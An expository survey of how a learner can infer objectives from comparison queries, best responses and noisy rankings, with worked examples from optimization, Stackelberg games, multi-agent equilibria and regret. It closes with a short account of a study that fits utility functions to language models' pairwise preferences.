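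*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) proves that error-free comparisons are almost as good as exact values when the objective is to minimize a smooth, convex function of d settings. Convexity means that the function has a single valley. Let A = L × R² / ε, where L limits how sharply the function can curve, R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and ε is how far above the minimum value the result may be. A larger A means a more demanding target. The paper's method needs about d√A comparisons, ignoring logarithms, and the best methods that use exact values need about d√A measurements.

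Error-free comparisons can't show how steep the cost is, so the method relies only on directions. In each round, the learner

1. compares nearby points to find the direction in which the cost falls fastest
2. searches along this direction for the lowest point
3. searches the plane that passes through the starting point, this lowest point and the sum of all the directions found so far.

If the searches were exact, the excess cost after K rounds would be at most 2LR²/K², so ten times as many rounds would make this bound 100 times smaller. With d = 100 settings and A = 400, d√A is 2,000, while the rates of two earlier comparison methods give 40,000 and 10,000. The logarithms aren't trivial, since the main one is about 11 in this example.

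A meter that gives exact values of the objective is at least as informative as comparisons here, because two readings always determine the result of one comparison. The advantage is small, though, because to find the minimum the learner mostly needs to know which direction lowers the objective, and it can learn this from a comparison.

Errors needn't make much difference if every answer has the same fixed chance above one half of being right, since the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. But people find close options harder to tell apart, and a search for the minimum leads to closer and closer options. Noisy measurements have a similar weakness. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) found that the search converges at the same rate with noisy comparisons as with noisy measurements when costs are strongly convex, meaning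 that they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed bowl.

**When the objective is an average.** Comparisons can fail completely if each one concerns a single random case and the learner wants the best result on average. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) gives an example with one setting, z. In the first version, the loss is 3z on half of the prompts and −z on the other half. The average is z, so the learner should lower z. In the second version, the losses are z and −3z. The average is −z, so the learner should raise z. An error-free agent gives the same answers in both versions, because it always prefers a lower z on the first half of the prompts and a higher z on the second. This is Whitfill and Slocum's problem again, but here the learner can't even tell whether to raise or lower z.

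Logistic errors solve this problem. If the consistency factor is 1 and the agent compares z = 0 with z = 0.1, then in the first version it picks z = 0 on 57.4% of the first kind of prompt and 47.5% of the second, or 52.5% overall. In the second version, the overall rate is 47.5%. The learner can therefore tell which way to move without knowing the choice curve, as long as the curve is the same for every prompt. It also avoids the spelling-mistake problem, because the two settings are so similar that a stronger preference still visibly changes the choice rate. For a language model, this requires that small changes to the model change the quality of each response only slightly.

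The method needs many comparisons. As in the courier's near tie, telling 52.5% from an even split takes about 1,600 comparisons, and a real model has many more settings than one. To estimate the slope in all d directions with an error of ε, Chen and colleagues compare the current settings with settings changed slightly in random directions. Smaller changes give a more accurate slope but bring the choice rate closer to one half. With the best size of change, the method takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons if the cost function's slope changes smoothly, or d²/ε³ if its curvature does too. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons in the first case and 8 times as many in the second. Chen and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can improve on these rates, even if it knows the choice curve. When there is only one cost function and the agent never errs,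 halving the error in the slope's direction takes only about one more comparison for each setting.

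## Comparisons against observing the agent's best choice

When the courier picks one route from a list of eight, the learner finds out that this route is at least as good as each of the other seven. In general, a best response to a menu of K options gives K − 1 inequalities. A comparison is a best response to a menu of two, so it gives one inequality.

A learner that can ask only comparison queries can still find the best of K options. A knockout contest takes K − 1 error-free comparisons. No method can guarantee success with fewer unless the learner knows something about the objective, because every option except the winner has to lose at least once. If utility is linear, the learner may need far fewer. Suppose the eight routes are listed in order from the one that saves the most time to the one that saves the most money, and each is the best route for some weight. Utility then rises along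 the list up to the courier's favourite and falls after it. The learner can compare the two middle routes, discard half the list and repeat, so three comparisons are enough.

Replacing comparisons with observations of the agent's best choice is harder than the reverse. If the agent's favourite option is always available, the learner never finds out how the agent ranks the others. To find out, the learner has to remove the favourite or change the options, which it can't always do.

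### How the menu limits what a choice reveals

The table shows what the courier, whose true weight on time is 0.7, would choose from five menus. Each pair of numbers gives the time and money a route saves.

| Menu | Courier's choice | Possible weights on time |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 to 1 |
| The same two and (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| The same three, (0.92, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.92) | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.60 to 0.83 |
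| Every route whose two savings add up to at most 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 to 1 |
| Every route whose squared savings add up to at most 1 | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.7 |

The last menu is a quarter disc of radius 1. Its edge is the curve from the earlier fixed list of routes, where each weight has its own best point. At that point the two savings are in the same ratio as the two weights, here 7 to 3, so one answer gives the weight exactly, whereas the halving search needed six comparisons to get within 0.01. The fourth menu also contains infinitely many routes, but its edge is straight. Every courier who puts more than half the weight on time chooses the same corner, so the learner finds out no more than it would from the single comparison in the top row.

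The exact answer also requires the courier to find the best route. Suppose the courier settles for a route that saves 0.85 units of time and 0.53 of money. This route is only about 1% worse than the best one, but a learner that treats it as the best will estimate the weight at 0.62. Utility is nearly flat around the best route, so an almost perfect choice can still give a poor estimate.

### Setting prices for an unknown buyer

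A seller can get similarly detailed answers by setting prices. Roth, Ullman and Wu's *Watch and Learn* studies a retailer who doesn't know how much a buyer values different bundles of goods. The retailer announces prices, and the buyer purchases the bundle x that maximises its value v(x) minus its total price. If the buyer could have bought slightly more or slightly less of each good, each good's price must equal its marginal value (the value per unit of a little more of it), because otherwise the buyer would have changed the order. With ten goods, one purchase reveals ten marginal values.

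Suppose there is one good and v(x) = √x. At a price of p, the buyer purchases 1/(4p²) units, which is 4 units at a price of 0.25. The retailer learns that a buyer with 4 units values a small additional amount at 0.25 per unit, but not that the 4 units are worth 2 in total.

The retailer wants to maximise profit. If each unit costs 1 to make, the profit at price p is 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²). This isn't a concave function of the price, so standard methods for maximising concave functions may fail. But as a function of the quantity sold, x, the profit is √x/2 − x, which is concave. Roth and colleagues therefore have the retailer choose a target quantity and then search for the price that produces it, raising the price when the buyer takes too much and lowering it when the buyer takes too little. The retailer uses the resulting profit to help choose the next target. In this example, the best price is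 2, at which the buyer takes a sixteenth of a unit.

Roth and colleagues prove that the number of purchases needed is polynomial in the number of goods and in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed loss of profit. If the buyer never errs, log(1/ε) replaces 1/ε. The same approach can set road tolls for a city that observes only how traffic responds. However, the proof requires the value of extra units to fall at some minimum rate as the buyer buys more. If that value stayed constant, a tiny change in price could make the buyer switch from buying nothing to buying as much as possible.

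### When the best reply hides the others

In many problems, the agent chooses from a few separate actions. In a Stackelberg game, a leader announces a strategy and a follower replies with its best action. For example, an airport might announce how often it will patrol each terminal, knowing that an attacker will then pick a target. The leader's strategy is usually a set of probabilities, and the leader has to learn enough about the follower's objective to choose them well.

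Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, divide the possible announcements into regions according to the follower's best reply. On the boundary between two regions, the follower finds two replies equally good. If two announcements get different replies, a binary search along the line between them finds a boundary point, and a few more searches nearby locate the whole boundary. But if a third reply is best somewhere along the line, the search may find a different boundary from the one the learner wanted. With a comparison query, the learner could avoid this by asking the follower to compare only the two relevant replies.

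Small regions are also easy to miss. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that in the worst case the number of best-response queries grows exponentially with the number of actions the leader has. In the paper's example, the leader does much better if it can induce one particular reply, but that reply is best for the follower only when the leader divides its probability almost evenly among one particular half of its actions. With 30 actions there are about 155 million possible halves. Each announcement tests at most one of them, and a failure gives no information about the rest.

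Comparison queries would solve this example in 30 questions. The follower also has an ordinary reply whose payoff is the same whatever the leader does. If the leader puts all its probability on one action, the special reply beats the ordinary one when that action is in the hidden half and loses to it otherwise. The learner could therefore ask the follower to compare these two replies once for each of the leader's 30 actions. A best-response query can't get this information, because in each of those 30 cases the follower has a third reply that beats both.

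Many games are easier than this. Peng and colleagues give a method that needs only polynomially many queries if either player has a fixed number of actions. For a security game with n targets, the number of queries is proportional to n³ times the number of bits in each payoff. In these games, the attacker's payoff from a target depends only on how well the defender protects that target, so the defender can look for tempting targets it doesn't yet know about by announcing a single strategy that leaves all of them unguarded.

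The original method also assumed that the follower would break ties in whatever way the algorithm needed. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and several others, but the worst case is still exponential.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (2023) proves that even when rewards are linear, a leader may need exponentially many rounds as the number of dimensions grows. The follower always gives the best reply, so the leader never sees what the other replies would lead to. If the leader could choose the replies itself, it would learn much faster.

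### What imperfect choices add

A follower who sometimes picks a worse reply gives the leader information about options that a perfect follower would never take. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, use the logistic choice model for menus of any length, which game theorists call quantal response:

P(j) = exp(λ × u(j)) / Σ over all options k of exp(λ × u(k)).

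Here λ is the consistency factor. As with pairs, a leader who knows λ can calculate utility differences from choice rates. With one menu of n options, the leader can calculate all n − 1 differences between any one option and the others.

In their example, the follower always receives 0.9 for reply A and 1 for reply B, so a perfect follower never picks A. Experiments on people have put λ between 4 and 16 when payoffs range from 0 to 1, and at λ = 8 the follower picks A 31% of the time. The leader has two actions. The first earns the leader 100 if the follower picks A and 0.9 if the follower picks B. The second loses 99 if the follower picks A and earns 1.1 if the follower picks B. The leader should choose the second action against a perfect follower, but at λ = 8 that action loses about 30 on average, while the first earns about 32.

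Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with m actions who can observe exact choice rates needs no more than m announcements to recover the follower's payoffs, however many replies the follower has. The leader can play each of its actions in turn. It can't detect a constant added to all of the follower's payoffs for one leader action, but such a constant never affects the follower's choices.

In practice, the leader sees one reply at a time and has to estimate the rates. The number of rounds is then on the order of

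m × log(mn/δ) / (ρ × ε²),

where n is the number of replies, δ is the allowed chance of failure, ρ is the lowest choice rate and ε/λ is the average error in the estimated payoffs. With ten actions on each side, a lowest rate of 1%, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 760,000 rounds, ignoring constants. That is polynomial, but still far too many for most leaders.

More consistent followers make ρ smaller. If one of two replies is worse by 0.5, the follower picks it 1.8% of the time when λ is 8 and 0.03% of the time when λ is 16. Wu and colleagues tested their method only in simulated games. Their results suggest that it can still work when followers don't match the formula exactly, but the leader has to know λ. Even a version designed for highly consistent followers did worse as λ rose further.

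*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each of several agents and sees whether they follow it. A perfectly rational agent switches to its best action. In the paper's quantal-response model, a less rational agent may switch to any action that is at least as good as the recommended one. The moderator can therefore note which switches ever happen and, in effect, compare the recommended action with every alternative. It doesn't use how often each switch happens, so it doesn't need to know how consistent the agents are.

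They prove that best responses can leave more of the objective undetermined, using two games in which one player has four actions. The table gives this player's payoff when the other player chooses b₁ and when the other player chooses b₂.

| Action | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 or 8 | 0 or 8 |
| a₂ | 3 or 6.5 | 2 or 7 |
| a₃ | 5 or 4.5 | 6 or 3 |
| a₄ | 8 or 0 | 8 or 0 |

In both games, a₄ is best if the chance of b₂ is below 40%, a₃ is best from 40% to 50%, a₂ from 50% to 67%, and a₁ above that. Observing the player's best action therefore never shows which game is being played, but a single comparison between two actions can. If the chance of b₂ is 57%, a₂ is best in both games, but a₃ is better than a₁ in the first game (4.7 to 4.6) and worse in the second (4.3 to 4.6).

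With quantal responses, the moderator can usually recover each agent's payoffs except for their scale and any amount that depends only on what the other agents do. The exceptions include games in which one action is never better than another and sometimes worse. The number of different recommendation schemes is on the order of

n × m × M × log(1/ε),

where n is now the number of agents, m is the most actions any of them has, M is the number of combinations of actions and ε is the allowed error. Three agents with four actions each have 64 combinations, but ten such agents have over a million.

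The moderator must also repeat each scheme until it is confident that a missing switch would have appeared. For an agent with four actions and an allowed failure chance of 5%, the bound on repeats is about 90 when the agent's consistency factor times the largest payoff difference is 2, and about 36,000 when that product is 8. The bound grows without limit as the agent approaches perfect rationality. A direct comparison query avoids this problem because it gets the same information even from an agent who never errs.

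A moderator that only wants agents to follow its advice doesn't have to tell the two games apart. With Alanqary and colleagues' method, the agents' total incentive to deviate grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, whether the agents give best or quantal responses.

### Demonstrations as imperfect best responses

People often teach robots by demonstration, for example by steering an arm through a task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such demonstrations, usually assuming they are close to the best possible behaviour. Bıyık (2022) argues in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that they rarely are, because robots are hard to operate remotely, have many joints to control and can demand more attention than a person has. A clumsy movement may then reflect the difficulty of controlling the robot more than the person's objective.

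A demonstration still contains much more detail than a comparison, since it includes an action at every moment. The learner can therefore form a rough belief about the objective from demonstrations, then refine it with comparisons. Suppose the courier demonstrates the route that saves 0.85 units of time and 0.53 of money, which suggests a weight of 0.62. If such estimates are always within 0.1 of the truth, the weight lies between 0.52 and 0.72, and the learner can find it to within 0.01 with four error-free comparisons, instead of the six it would need without the demonstration. The saving is larger with more features. With ten features, cutting the range of each of the nine free weights to a fifth would save about 20 comparisons.

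The learner shouldn't completely rule out weights outside the range, because the demonstration may be worse than the learner assumes. More demonstrations won't help if the controls bias them all in the same way, for instance by preventing fast movements. Comparisons don't have this problem, because the robot produces both movements and the person only has to judge them.

Bıyık reports that learning from comparative feedback outperformed standard inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations alone. This supports adding comparisons to demonstrations but doesn't measure how many comparisons a demonstration saves. The thesis also extends pairwise questions to menus of several movements, from which a person picks the best. Each answer can then carry more information, but people may make more mistakes. With a consistency factor of 10, the courier would pick the best of the five routes in the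 third menu above only 45% of the time, because two of the others are nearly as good.

### When the learner can't observe a best choice

Fabiani and Bemporad (2022), in *An active learning method for solving competitive multi-agent decision-making and control problems*, show that when agents readily give best responses, a learner can predict a stable outcome without knowing the agents' costs. In one example, electric car owners each plan when to charge, and the price depends on total demand. The learner tells each owner what the others will do, and the owner replies with the schedule they would choose. The learner fits a linear model to each owner's reactions, predicts a set of schedules that no owner would want to change, and asks about those next. If the models converge, the prediction is correct.

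An owner's choice is less informative when a limit restricts it. If the charger runs at full power all night, the learner can infer that the owner wouldn't want less electricity at that price, but not how much more the owner would buy with a more powerful charger. The learner may also be unable to vary the menu. Wu and colleagues point out that a company may not be able to keep changing its prices just to see how customers react.

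Some agents will also want to keep their best choices secret. In *Learning a Stackelberg Leader's Incentives from Optimal Commitments*, Chen, Deng and colleagues consider an outsider who opens many accounts on an online platform, each with a different customer profile, and records how the platform treats each one. After polynomially many queries, the outsider knows enough about the platform's objective to work out which false profile would get the best treatment. Letchford and colleagues assume that each follower is new or doesn't think ahead, which avoids the related problem of followers misleading the leader. A long series of comparisons could reveal as much as best choices do, but an agent can answer a few without disclosing which option it would choose from everything available.

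Often the agent doesn't know its best choice. For example, an engineer can tell which of two test runs is better but can't find the best controller settings. Krupa and Bemporad's method needs only such comparisons, even when several agents affect one another.

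## Learning the objectives of several agents who affect one another

When agents affect one another, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose two couriers each decide how many hours a day to work in the same district. The more one works, the fewer parcels remain for the other. Each courier's ideal is 6 hours minus half of the other's hours, and each tries to minimize the squared difference between the hours they work and that ideal. If the second courier works 2 hours, the first wants to work 5. But then the second wants to work 3.5, which changes the first's ideal again.

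The adjustments stop at a Nash equilibrium, a set of decisions in which no agent would gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Here each courier works 4 hours, because 6 minus half of 4 is 4.

Agents may also share a limit. If a permit allows the couriers 6 hours in total, the hours open to one depend on how many the other takes. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching to another decision that the limits still allow. The permit rules out 4 hours each. If the couriers take 3 hours each, both would like 4.5 but can't have more than 3, so this is an equilibrium. Every other way of dividing the 6 hours, such as 5 and 1, is also an equilibrium. Even a learner who knew both objectives exactly couldn't tell which split the couriers would end up with.

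With several agents, a comparison query asks one agent to choose between two of its own decisions while the others' decisions stay fixed. If the second courier works 4 hours, the first courier's ideal is 4 hours, so the first prefers 3 hours to 5.5. If the second works only 1 hour, the first's ideal is 5.5 hours, so the first prefers 5.5 hours to 3.

### Fitting a stand-in game

Krupa and Bemporad assume that the learner knows all the limits but none of the costs. Their learner gives each agent a stand-in cost and adjusts it to fit the agent's answers. If x is the agent's own decision and y contains everyone else's, the stand-in cost is

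½ xᵀPx + qᵀx + yᵀAx.

For a courier, all the letters in the formula are single numbers. P sets how steeply the cost rises on either side of the ideal, q sets the ideal when the other courier doesn't work, and A sets how the other courier's hours shift that ideal. With P = 2, q = −12 and A = 1, the cost is lowest at x = (12 − y)/2, which is the courier's true ideal. The formula has no term that depends on y alone, because such a term would never affect an answer.

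The learner fits these numbers with the modified logistic formula described earlier. If the stand-in costs of the two options are C₁ and C₂, the chance of preferring the first is

σ((C₂ − C₁) / d), where d = ln(1 + distance between the options).

The distance is the largest difference in any one component. A tiny constant inside the logarithm keeps d above zero. Suppose the second courier works 4 hours and the first compares working 3 hours with 2.9. The costs differ by 0.21, so the ordinary logistic formula gives a 55% chance of choosing 3 hours. Dividing the cost difference by d, which is 0.095, raises this chance to 90%.

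In each round, the learner asks every agent one question. It prepares the two options as follows:

1. It picks a random allowed decision for each agent and adds a penalty to the agent's stand-in cost, equal to δ/2 times the squared distance from that decision. The equilibrium of the game with these penalties gives every agent's first option.
2. It removes the penalties, holds the other agents at this equilibrium and computes each agent's best reply. This reply, plus some random noise, is the agent's second option.

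For example, suppose the stand-in costs are already correct, δ is 2, and the random decisions are 1 hour for the first courier and 7 for the second. The penalties move the equilibrium from 4 hours each to 2 for the first courier and 6 for the second. When the second courier works 6 hours, the first courier's best reply is 3, so the first compares 2 hours with about 3. When the first courier works 2 hours, the second courier's best reply is 5, so the second compares 6 hours with about 5.

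The noise can push the second option slightly past a limit. Krupa and Bemporad allow this because an equilibrium often lies exactly on a limit, and answers about options just beyond it help the learner fit the costs there. If it makes no sense to ask an agent about a forbidden option, the learner can leave out the noise.

The learner explores less as the rounds go on. In round k of K, it multiplies the initial δ by (1 − k/K)⁵ and the initial noise by (1 − k/K)³. Halfway through, δ is 1/32 of its initial value and the noise is 1/8 of its initial value. The questions therefore cover a wide range of decisions at first and later concentrate around the estimated equilibrium. Small minimum values keep the two options from becoming identical. After each round the learner refits every stand-in cost, and at the end it returns the equilibrium of the last stand-in game, which always stays within the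 limits because the learner knows them.

The agents' first options together form one joint plan. Four agents on a real system would therefore need five test runs per round, one for the joint plan and one for each agent's alternative.

### Tests on shared controllers

Krupa and Bemporad tested the method on simulated systems that are unstable without control. Each agent controlled some of the inputs and had to choose its gains, the numbers that convert the system's state into that agent's inputs. Each agent first compared 50 random pairs, then answered one question in each of 100 or 200 rounds.

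The table shows the smallest and largest systems. An agent's deviation is the squared distance between its learned gains and its true best reply to the others, and the table reports the largest deviation in each system. Dividing that deviation by the number of gains and taking the square root gives a typical error per gain, which makes the two systems easier to compare.

| System | Rounds | Worst deviation | Typical error per gain |
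|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 12 gains each | 100 | 0.097 | 0.090 |
| 3 agents, 12 gains each | 200 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 4 agents, 36 gains each | 100 | 0.301 | 0.091 |
| 4 agents, 36 gains each | 200 | 0.215 | 0.077 |

With 100 rounds, the typical errors were almost the same. Doubling the number of rounds more than halved the error in the smallest system but cut it by only about 15% in the largest.

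The remaining errors had little effect on how well the systems ran. Krupa and Bemporad started each system from 100 random states and compared its running costs with those at the true equilibrium. After 200 rounds, the typical difference was 0.1% of the range of costs in the smallest system and 1.2% in the largest.

These results don't show that the learner found the agents' objectives. In the largest system, each stand-in cost has 4,590 adjustable numbers, and each agent gave only 250 answers. Many different functions would fit those answers equally well. Krupa and Bemporad aim only to predict preferences correctly near the equilibrium, and suggest that this could suit agents who want to keep their objectives private. But a learner couldn't rely on the stand-in costs to predict what would happen under very different limits or after one agent left.

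The simulated answers also made the task easier than it might be in practice. Each agent always preferred the gains closer to its true best reply, and the researchers used the same distance to score the results. When the other agents stay fixed, the square of this distance is exactly quadratic, like the stand-in cost. An engineer comparing two test runs might have an objective that the stand-in cost fits less well, and would sometimes make mistakes.

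Krupa and Bemporad don't prove that the method converges, and in the tests the estimates approached the equilibrium unevenly. They also ran it on two games from earlier papers, one with ten agents. They tried four initial strengths of exploration, ten times each, and found good approximations throughout. They averaged the last five estimates to reduce the effect of the random noise in these games.

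### What comparisons reveal about a game

The stand-in costs can be wrong and still give the right pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, because that equilibrium depends only on how each agent ranks its own options given what the others do. Any two games that produce the same answers to pairwise comparisons therefore have the same pure equilibria. Barakat (2026) proves in *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* that such games can still differ in external regret and coarse correlated equilibria.

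External regret is an agent's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by making the best single decision in every round. An algorithm has no regret in the long run if this difference, averaged over the rounds, shrinks to zero or below.

In Barakat's example, a courier can send parcels over a bridge or by a side road, and a rival uses the bridge every other day. The courier always uses the bridge.

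| Day | Cost of bridge | Cost of side road | Squared cost of bridge | Squared cost of side road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival on the bridge | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Rival elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

With the original costs, the courier's costs total 3 every two days, the same as they would have on the side road, so there is no regret. Squaring the costs raises the total to 9, compared with 5 on the side road, so the regret grows by 4 every two days. (Barakat uses the exponential function instead of the square, with the same effect.) Squaring doesn't change which road the courier prefers on either day, so a learner who sees only error-free comparisons can't tell whether the courier has any regret.

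A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint plans. If a mediator were to draw a plan from it and tell each agent what to do, no agent could expect to do better by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed decision. When every agent uses a no-regret algorithm, their average play approaches such an equilibrium.

Suppose the mediator always sends the courier over the bridge and sends the rival there half the time. If the rival has no preference between the routes, this is a coarse correlated equilibrium with the original costs but not with the squared costs, under which the courier would do better by committing to the side road.

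Barakat also shows that a distribution remains a coarse correlated equilibrium under every set of costs that fits the answers if and only if it puts all its probability on pure Nash equilibria. To see why, suppose the learner multiplies the courier's costs by 10 on the days when the rival is on the bridge, and leaves the other days alone. Every comparison holds the rival's decision fixed, so the answers stay the same. But the bridge now costs 30 in total and the side road 21. Scaling costs like this can make a loss in any one situation outweigh the gains in all the others. A distribution therefore remains a coarse correlated equilibrium under every such scaling only if each agent is making its best reply in every situation that the mediator might draw.

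Some games have no such distribution. Suppose one shopkeeper on a street wants to be as close as possible to a rival, and the rival wants to be as far away as possible. Wherever they settle, one of them wants to move, so there is no pure Nash equilibrium. Comparisons therefore can't identify a coarse correlated equilibrium that holds under every cost scale.

### Adjusting decisions without fitting costs

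Barakat then gives a learning method that never estimates a cost function. Like the comparison-based search for a minimum described earlier, it compares nearby options to find which way the cost falls, without using the steepness.

In each round, all the agents do the following at once:

1. Each agent picks a random direction.
2. It compares a small change in this direction with an equal change in the opposite direction, while the others' decisions stay fixed.
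3. It takes a step towards the option it prefers.

The method also keeps the agents slightly inside their limits so that both test options are always available. When each agent chooses a single number, the only directions to test are up and down. Suppose the couriers start at 2 and 6 hours and test changes of half an hour. The first courier compares 1.5 with 2.5 hours and prefers 2.5, because the ideal is currently 3. The second compares 5.5 with 6.5 and prefers 5.5, because the ideal is currently 5. If each step is a quarter of an hour, they move to 2.25 and 5.75 and reach the equilibrium of 4 hours each after eight rounds.

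Barakat proves two kinds of guarantee. One applies whatever the other agents do, even if they aren't learning at all. It concerns a new kind of regret, which replaces differences in cost with directions:

directional regret = the largest value, over fixed decisions y, of Σ D × (x − y).

The sum runs over the rounds. For a courier, x is the number of hours worked in a round, and D is 1 if the cost was rising with hours at that point and −1 if it was falling. In practice the method estimates D by comparing options a small distance apart. The expected regret measured this way is at most on the order of

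R√(mT) / ν,

where R is the width of the agent's range of decisions, m is how many numbers the agent chooses, T is the number of rounds, and ½ + ν is the chance that an answer is correct. For an error-free courier who can work up to 8 hours, the full bound is 16√T. After 10,000 rounds, the average regret is at most 0.16 hours per round.

Directional regret doesn't depend on the cost scale, but it also doesn't measure how much an agent loses. The courier who always uses the bridge has zero directional regret because the cost rises with the share of parcels sent over the bridge on one day and falls on the next, so the two days cancel out. If the squared costs are the real ones, the courier's cost is still 9 instead of 5.

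The distance between the test options also matters, because comparing two options near a minimum that is steeper on one side than the other can give the agent the wrong direction. Barakat constructs a sequence of decisions for which the regret measured by comparisons never exceeds 0.02, while the regret measured by exact directions grows by at least 1 per round. This is less serious than it sounds, because the decisions get closer and closer to the best one. The exact measure counts a wrong direction in full even when following it does almost no harm.

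The other guarantee is that the agents' decisions converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. If there are finitely many equilibria, they settle on one. This requires an ordinal potential, a single hidden function that ranks each agent's own options in the same way as the agent does, whatever the others are doing. The two couriers have one:

(x − 4)² + (y − 4)² + (x − 4)(y − 4).

Whenever either courier switches to hours they prefer, this function falls. It is lowest at 4 hours each.

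The theorem also requires the costs and the potential to be smooth. For each agent, the slopes of its cost and of the potential must be zero at the same points. When the other agents stay fixed, an agent's cost must have no low point above its minimum where the agent could get stuck. The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as when the step in round t is proportional to 1/t. The distance between the test options must shrink to zero. The last condition is technical and holds whenever the number of equilibria is finite.

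The theorem also requires each agent's limits to be separate from the others', so it doesn't cover the couriers' shared permit, which Krupa and Bemporad's method can handle. The theorem doesn't cover the two shops on the street either, because they don't have a potential. It gives no bound on how many rounds the agents need to reach an equilibrium.

Barakat allows wrong answers but assumes that the chance of a correct one is the same for every pair, which may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. People usually find close options harder to tell apart, and the theorem requires the options to get increasingly close. Suppose a courier's answers follow the logistic model with a consistency factor of 1. At one hour from the ideal, the courier compares options 0.1 hours to either side and answers correctly 60% of the time. At 0.1 hours from the ideal, with options 0.01 hours to either side, the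 rate falls to 50.1%. Krupa and Bemporad's later questions also involve increasingly similar options, and their simulated agents never made mistakes, so neither paper shows how well people could guide the last part of the search.

### When rankings can keep ordinary regret low

If mistakes become rarer as the difference between options grows, their frequency indicates how strong the preferences are, and a learner may be able to control ordinary regret. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is possible. The learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and receives a ranking instead of numerical utilities. The rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the logistic model to longer lists and is identical to it for two options.

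Suppose an app recommends one of two meals to a stream of customers, each of whom ranks the meals once and leaves. The customers have a consistency factor of 10. Liu and colleagues' proof compares two possible groups of customers:

| Group | Value of meal A compared with meal B | Average | How often A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.5 for 4 in 13, +0.15 for the rest | −0.05 | 57% |
| Second | −0.02 for 58%, +0.1 for the rest | +0.03 | 57% |

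The app should recommend B to the first group and A to the second, but the rankings look the same in both cases. If it recommends A a fraction p of the time, it loses 0.05p per customer with the first group and 0.03(1 − p) with the second. Whatever p is, one of these losses is at least 0.01875, so regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of customers. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so customers who strongly dislike A lower its share of first places by much less than they lower its average value.

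The learner can keep regret low if utilities change slowly. It pools its most recent rankings and uses how often each action ranks above a reference action to estimate the difference in their utilities. It then passes these estimates to a standard algorithm designed for numerical utilities. Pooling more rankings reduces random error, but the older ones may be out of date. Liu and colleagues prove that average regret shrinks to zero as long as the total change in utilities grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

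Their bound on the random error is proportional to

(exp(c) + 1)² / (c × √n),

where c is the consistency factor and n is the number of pooled rankings. Raising c from 1 to 10 makes this bound about 3.5 million times larger, because very consistent agents rarely make mistakes. The bound also grows when c is close to zero, because the rankings are then almost random.

A regular customer might instead rank meals by their average quality so far. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, this average can change by at most 0.002 per round after 1,000 rounds, however sharply individual utilities jump. The learner can therefore keep regret low without assuming that utilities change slowly, provided the customer ranks every meal and the consistency factor stays constant. If the customer can judge only the meals the app has recommended, the proof again requires utilities to change slowly. If the rankings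 are nearly error-free, no algorithm can guarantee low regret in either case.

These results extend to games. If every agent uses a suitable version of the algorithm, which changes its strategy only gradually, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is consistent with Barakat's theorem, which concerns answers that reveal nothing about the strength of preferences.

Agents with error-free rankings can still reach an equilibrium in some games through fictitious play, in which each agent always chooses its best response to what the others have done in the past. If an agent ranks its actions by their average utility so far, the top one is this best response. However, fictitious play can't guarantee low regret against an arbitrary opponent.

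Liu and colleagues tested their algorithms on random two-player games with ten actions per player. In every setting, the amount a player could gain by committing to one fixed action fell over time. They also simulated a service that chooses among four language models for each user request, with a reward model in place of the user, and the service's average regret fell too. But the games ran for 10 million rounds, and the learner pooled at least 50,000 rankings for each estimate, far more than a person could provide.

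## Inferring an AI model's objective from its choices between pairs

Developers use people's comparisons to train language models, but researchers can also treat a model as the agent, asking it to choose between pairs of options and fitting a utility function to its answers. If training has given the model goals that its developers didn't intend, its answers might reveal them.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the objectives of 23 language models from their choices between pairs of outcomes. They compiled 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They presented two outcomes in each prompt, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

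A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran each prompt ten times, and they reversed the order of the options. If a model answered "A" every time in both orders, they counted this as an even split between the two outcomes.

They then fitted Thurstone's Gaussian model, but gave each outcome its own amount of noise as well as its own average utility. Suppose two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility. If the noise on each has a standard deviation of 1, the AI model should choose the better one 76% of the time. If one outcome is more ambiguous and its noise has a standard deviation of 3, the rate falls to 62%.

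The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues started with random pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. After each fit, they added pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far. This method predicted choices more accurately than asking about the same number of random pairs. Researchers still use it. For example, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) covers another list of 500 items with 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of all the pairs.

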